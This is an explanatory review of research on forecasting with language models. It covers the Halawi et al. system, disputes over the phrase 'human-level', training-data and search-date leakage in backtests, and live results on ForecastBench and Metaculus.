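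The .003 improvement is no larger than the standard error of the crowd's score, so it would be weak evidence on its own. On questions where the crowd's forecast was between .3 and .7, the researchers report that an equal mix of the crowd's and the system's forecasts scored .233, compared with .240 for the crowd and .238 for the system.

Later work supports the general finding. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 322 prediction-market questions, each at five dates. The system scored .126 and the market scored .111 (lower is better), but a weighted average of the two, with about one-third of the weight on the system, scored .106.

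In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) studied the question on a larger scale, testing four openly available models on 4,974 resolved questions. The models had no access to news or to the existing forecasts, which came from markets, crowds and statistical models. The best single model scored .0946, about 25% worse than the existing forecasts' .0757. But adding the models' forecasts to the existing ones, with weights learned separately for each source, improved the score to .0732, or by about 3.4%. The 2024 results were similar. The system scored 20% worse than the crowd, but adding its forecasts to the crowd's improved the crowd's score by about 2%.

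Tiwari and colleagues also show that a weaker forecaster helps when its disagreements with the crowd tend to point towards the truth. If the model is usually higher than the crowd when the crowd is too low, and lower when the crowd is too high, moving the crowd's forecast part of the way towards the model's will improve it. Disagreement unrelated to the crowd's errors doesn't help, however large it is.

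The benefit of mixing the models' forecasts with the crowd's was clear on Manifold and INFER but close to zero on Polymarket. Across markets and crowds, the combined weight on the models fell from .20 where participation was lowest to .03 where it was highest. This may be because busy markets already reflect most of the information a model can add, but the study does not establish that. When the researchers gave the models the existing forecast, the benefit fell by about half, presumably because the models' forecasts then differed from it in less useful ways.

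On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the improvement was similar in size but too uncertain to rule out no improvement. The models also could not search for news, so the study does not show how much a system like the 2024 one would add.

### The dispute over "human-level"

FutureSearch objected to how Halawi and colleagues described their main result. Halawi and colleagues had called an improvement of more than .02 over a constant 50% forecast "a large margin" when discussing the unaided models, but they described a system that trailed the crowd by .03 as near human level. FutureSearch argued that they could just as well have reported that a large margin remained between language models and people.

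The company disclosed that it has a commercial interest in the question, since much of its own work would be obsolete if simple systems built around language models could forecast better than people. But it also praised the paper's serious methodology and called it by far the best of the four AI forecasting papers it reviewed. One of its criticisms, that the system's search turned up YouTube links and tweets, appears to be mistaken. The paper's sample question lists such links because the researchers extracted them from the question's own page.

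Whether the .03 gap between the system and the crowd is large depends on the comparison. The system's improvement over a constant 50% forecast was about 70% of the crowd's. Measured against a forecast of each platform's usual share of yes answers, which scores .22, it was a little under 60%. But FutureSearch cites average scores of .146 for groups of superforecasters and .195 for all participants on Good Judgment Open, so .03 is a substantial part of the roughly .05 difference between an elite group and an ordinary crowd.

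A commenter on FutureSearch's critique asked whether the crowd aggregate was an unfairly high bar. FutureSearch agreed that the bar is high but replied that a few very good individuals reach roughly the same level, and that the papers' authors had chosen the comparison themselves. In 2024, FutureSearch thought that AI systems could be better than average or even experienced forecasters, but that none was likely to be close to the crowd or to the top 2% of forecasters on Metaculus.

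The disagreement is partly about what "human-level" means. Halawi and colleagues did not compare the system with individual forecasters, so their results do not directly measure how many people it would beat. FutureSearch defines a human-level system as one that performs as well as the crowd on a large number of randomly selected questions. The full test set comes fairly close to that requirement, and the system did worse than the crowd on it. The selective setting does not meet the requirement, because the researchers chose the forecasts partly by how uncertain the crowd was.

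The abstract also made the selective result sound broader than it was. In both the February and conference versions, Halawi and colleagues wrote that the system surpasses the crowd "in some settings". On the conference website, they used the more accurate phrase "in a certain relaxed setting", where "relaxed" means that the system may choose when to forecast. The abstract does not mention that this setting covers 22% of the forecasts, or that the crowd did little better than a coin toss there.

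## Whether the models could already know the answers, and what live tests show

The system's score of .179 measures forecasting skill only if the system received no information from after the retrieval dates. Such information could have come from the models' training data, the news search or the choice of questions.

### Training data

Every test question opened after 1 June 2023, so the models' training data should have contained nothing from after that date. But Halawi and colleagues give two different cutoffs for GPT-4-1106-Preview, which writes the search queries and makes three of the six forecasts. The main text and the table of models give April 2023, while an appendix on leakage gives December 2023, in which case the training data would cover most of the test period.

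The December date is almost certainly a mistake. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's cutoff can't be later than its release, and OpenAI released this model on 6 November 2023 (hence the "1106" in its name). But the April date doesn't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers become unreliable, and a stated cutoff may not cover user feedback that the developer collected later and used for training. If this model's training data ran up to its release, it would include the first five months of the test period.

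The researchers checked whether the models could already know the answers by asking them about 20 major events, which the researchers date to between June and September 2023. One question was who won that year's Turkish presidential election, which actually took place in May. The models answered none of the 20 correctly. GPT-4-1106-Preview correctly answered all of another 20 questions about events between November 2022 and January 2023, so the method can detect knowledge that a model has.

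Zero out of 20 is reassuring, but there could still be some leakage. If a model has information about a share *q* of such events, the chance that it fails on all 20 is (1 − *q*)²⁰. This drops to 5% when *q* is about .14, so at 95% confidence the share could be as high as 14%. That much leakage would matter, because a forecaster with a true score of .208 would score .179 if it had the answers to 14% of the questions and those questions were as hard as the rest. The real share was probably lower, because a model is more likely to have information about major events than about the subjects of most forecasting questions.

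Direct questions can also fail to reveal what a model has learned. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden met President Xi in 2023. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added an instruction saying that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They caution that it may have been a good guess, since the press had already discussed in October a possible November visit.

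A model can also benefit from leakage without being able to recall the outcome. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) represent leakage as moving a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from the value it would have without leakage to the outcome. The remaining error is 1 − *w* times the original, so the Brier score is multiplied by (1 − *w*)². When *w* is .3, the score falls by roughly half.

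The paper's other results provide the best evidence against serious leakage from training data. When the fine-tuned GPT-4-0613 makes all the forecasts, the system scores .182, almost as good as the full system's .179. OpenAI released GPT-4-0613 in June 2023 with a stated training cutoff of September 2021, and the fine-tuning used only questions that had resolved before June 2023, so its training data is very unlikely to have included the test outcomes. GPT-4-1106-Preview still wrote the search queries and could have searched for events that were in its own training data. But without news it scored only .208, slightly better than the older model's .219, and it should have done much better if its training data had contained many of the answers.

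In *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* (2024), researchers at the non-profit Center for AI Safety claimed that a system built on GPT-4o could outperform human crowds. Paleka and colleagues cite a public post in which Halawi questioned whether GPT-4o's training cutoff was early enough for that test. According to FutureSearch, Halawi also found that the result did not seem to hold on a different set of questions.

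### The smaller gap on the validation set

The system came much closer to the crowd on the validation questions than on the test questions. On the validation set, it scored .165 and the crowd scored .160, a gap of .005, compared with .030 on the test set. The validation score comes from GPT-4-1106-Preview alone, without the fine-tuned model. That version scored .186 on the test set, so its gap with the crowd grew from .005 to .037.

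Leakage is one possible explanation, though the paper does not establish it. All the validation questions had resolved before June 2023, and GPT-4-1106-Preview's training data ran to at least April, so that data may have included many of the answers. Halawi and colleagues tested how often each model could give the correct outcome of training and validation questions. GPT-4-1106-Preview did so for 39% of politics questions, 23% of sports questions and 14% of economics questions. Some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses, and the paper does not report results for training and validation questions separately.

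Prior knowledge of the answers can greatly distort a comparison. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested 15 models without search on questions from Manifold. The most capable commercial models appeared to be 35.8% better than small ones, but their lead fell to 8.9% on questions that resolved after every model's cutoff.

There are other explanations for the change in Halawi and colleagues' results:

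- **Question mix.** Polymarket and Manifold supplied 65% of the test questions but only 47% of the validation questions.
- **Forecast dates.** The validation score uses only the halfway date for each question, not the five-date schedule.
- **Tuning.** Some decline was likely because the researchers had tuned the system on the validation questions.

One comparison shows no sign of widespread leakage. With the number-only prompt and no news, the 14 unaided models averaged .246 on a sample of 200 validation questions and .247 on the test set. But most of those models had earlier cutoffs than GPT-4-1106-Preview, so the average could hide an advantage for that model.

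A drop in performance after a cutoff would not prove leakage, even with the same question mix and forecast dates. Training data legitimately gives a model more information about the period just before its cutoff, and this information becomes less useful as time passes. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none of the outcomes could have been in their training data. Four of the five still did better against the crowd on the earlier questions, by as much as .061.

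Zhang and Stadie prove that a backtest's scores alone are not enough to distinguish this effect from leakage, however many questions the backtest includes. One solution is to compare the model with a similar one whose cutoff is earlier than all the questions. GPT-4-0613 might have worked for this, but Halawi and colleagues do not report a separate validation score for it.

### Dates in the news search

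Most of the system's improvement over an unaided model comes from retrieved news, so answers leaked through the search could greatly inflate its measured accuracy. The researchers limited searches and linked pages by date, and they excluded links from users' comments because users may have posted some of them after the question resolved.

The date limits depend on publication dates, which can be wrong or fail to reflect later edits. When the system downloads an article, it gets the current version, which may differ from the one available on the retrieval date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, and limited the results to January through September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

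The ranking of search results can leak information about later events even when every page predates the cutoff. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, they prominently saw pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. They suspect that the search engine ranks old pages by what people now consider important.

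El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how common such failures are. They ran date-restricted Google searches for 393 resolved Metaculus questions and used a language model to inspect about 100 pages per question. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained later information that strongly pointed to the answer, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer outright. On 93 questions with such a revealing page, a model scored .242 using only clean pages and .108 using the pages with serious leaks.

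These rates probably overstate the problem for the 2024 system. El Lahib and colleagues audited general web search, which returns databases and other continually changing pages, while the 2024 system mostly reads news articles. Halawi and colleagues also ran their searches within months of the events, which left less time for edits. In the audit, the share of Google results containing any later information fell from about 46% for questions opened in 2021 and 2022 to 27% for those opened in 2025. But one of the system's two news services was Google News, and Halawi and colleagues report no comparable audit of the retrieved articles.

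More careful screening seems to work well. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) had eight recent models forecast 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. In one condition, the models could search only a fixed archive of pages saved before that date, which cannot contain later information. In another, they searched the live web, but a separate language model checked each page and withheld any that contained later information or had unclear timing. It withheld 16% of the pages.

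All eight models did slightly better with the live web than with the archive. The score of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, improved from about .180 to .174. Some leakage may have remained, or the web may have had useful pages that the archive lacked. The small size of the differences supports page-by-page screening, but the 2024 system relied on publication dates, a much weaker protection.

### Questions that had to resolve early

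A question's presence in a backtest can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues give an example from Halawi and colleagues' dataset: "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" The dataset includes only questions that had resolved by early 2024. This one could not have resolved to no before 2036, so the answer had to be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset had this problem. At that rate, about 35 of the 914 test questions would have it.

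A forecaster can exploit this clue only if it knows or guesses that the question has already resolved. The system's prompts present the retrieval date as today's date and don't mention a backtest. Fine-tuning could have taught the pattern indirectly, because long-deadline questions in the training data that resolved early would also have resolved yes. But the training targets stayed within .075 of the crowd's forecast, which limits how strongly the model could have learned the pattern from them.

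The possible effect on the overall score is also small. Even if the clue improved the system's score on 3.8% of the questions from .25 to a perfect 0, the average would improve by less than .01. These questions may be harder than usual for a forecaster that misses the clue, because they include only the cases in which the event happened early.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that fixing any of these problems would worsen the published scores. They argue that the results are hard to trust because the systems could have benefited from such shortcuts.

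### ForecastBench

Live tests avoid these problems because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made. Three of the 2024 paper's four researchers, Halawi, Zhang and Chen, helped to build one, the public benchmark *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). It releases 1,000 new questions every two weeks and gives AI teams 24 hours to answer. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the researchers generate others from regularly updated data, such as stock prices and counts of protests. Half of the 1,000 questions are about combinations of two events.

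For the first human comparison, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters answered questions from a subset of 200. The researchers took each group's median forecast. For market questions that had not yet resolved, they scored each forecast by its distance from the latest crowd forecast.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | .096 |
| Public median | .121 |
| Best model, given market prices | .122 |
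| Best model, without market prices | .136 |

The best model in both cases was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The superforecasters' lead over it was statistically significant.

Karger and colleagues reused the 2024 paper's search system and one of its reasoning prompts, but not its fine-tuned model. On the full set of 1,000 questions in this live test, adding news to a prompt that already included market prices worsened Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from .123 to .143 and GPT-4o's from .128 to .137. In the 2024 backtest, adding news had improved GPT-4-1106-Preview's score from .206 to .186.

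Leakage in the backtest could explain part of this contrast, but so could differences between the tests. Market prices already reflect much of the news, and articles may not help much in predicting a stock price or a weather reading. The result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the earlier improvement.

Models have improved considerably since then. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, later reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 scored .101 and superforecasters .081, and that the public median had fallen from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd. In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The uncertainty ranges of the best systems and the superforecasters overlapped, and the institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts that autumn.

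Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a commercial interest in the question, disputed this conclusion in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that models might be copying market prices, noting that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of .994 with those prices. It also argued that many of the "market questions", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, were really questions about data. The new human forecasts should address the first objection, but testing for independent skill would require withholding market prices from the models.

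### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus runs live contests in which a team of the ten best bots competes against ten professional forecasters hand-picked by Metaculus. A score of 0 means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The scores are based on a logarithmic scoring rule, so they can't be compared with differences in Brier score.

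| Contest | Bots' score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

These figures come from Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*. The professionals' lead in spring 2026 was not statistically significant. The teams may still have differed, since the interval allows for a professional lead of almost 5 points. Even that would be much smaller than their lead in the second quarter of 2025.

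Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the site's users. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with news search ranked 33rd out of 1,130 participants in spring 2026. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 participants who had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it below the middle of that group. In July 2026, Alexander extrapolated from Metaculus data to estimate that the best specialised systems would score about 31 on one of Metaculus's scales, compared with 36 for top professionals.

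The human opponents in these live tests differ from the crowd in the 2024 paper, which was usually represented by a market price. The ForecastBench public were survey participants who spent about an hour on 20 questions and were probably easier to beat. The superforecasters and Metaculus professionals are selected experts and are probably harder to beat than an ordinary crowd, although only about eight superforecasters answered each question on average.

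Newer systems use stronger models, and many also search and reason differently, so their success in live tests cannot show whether leakage improved the 2024 system's backtest score. A direct check would be to run the complete 2024 system on unresolved questions and compare its forecasts with those of the crowds on the same five platforms.
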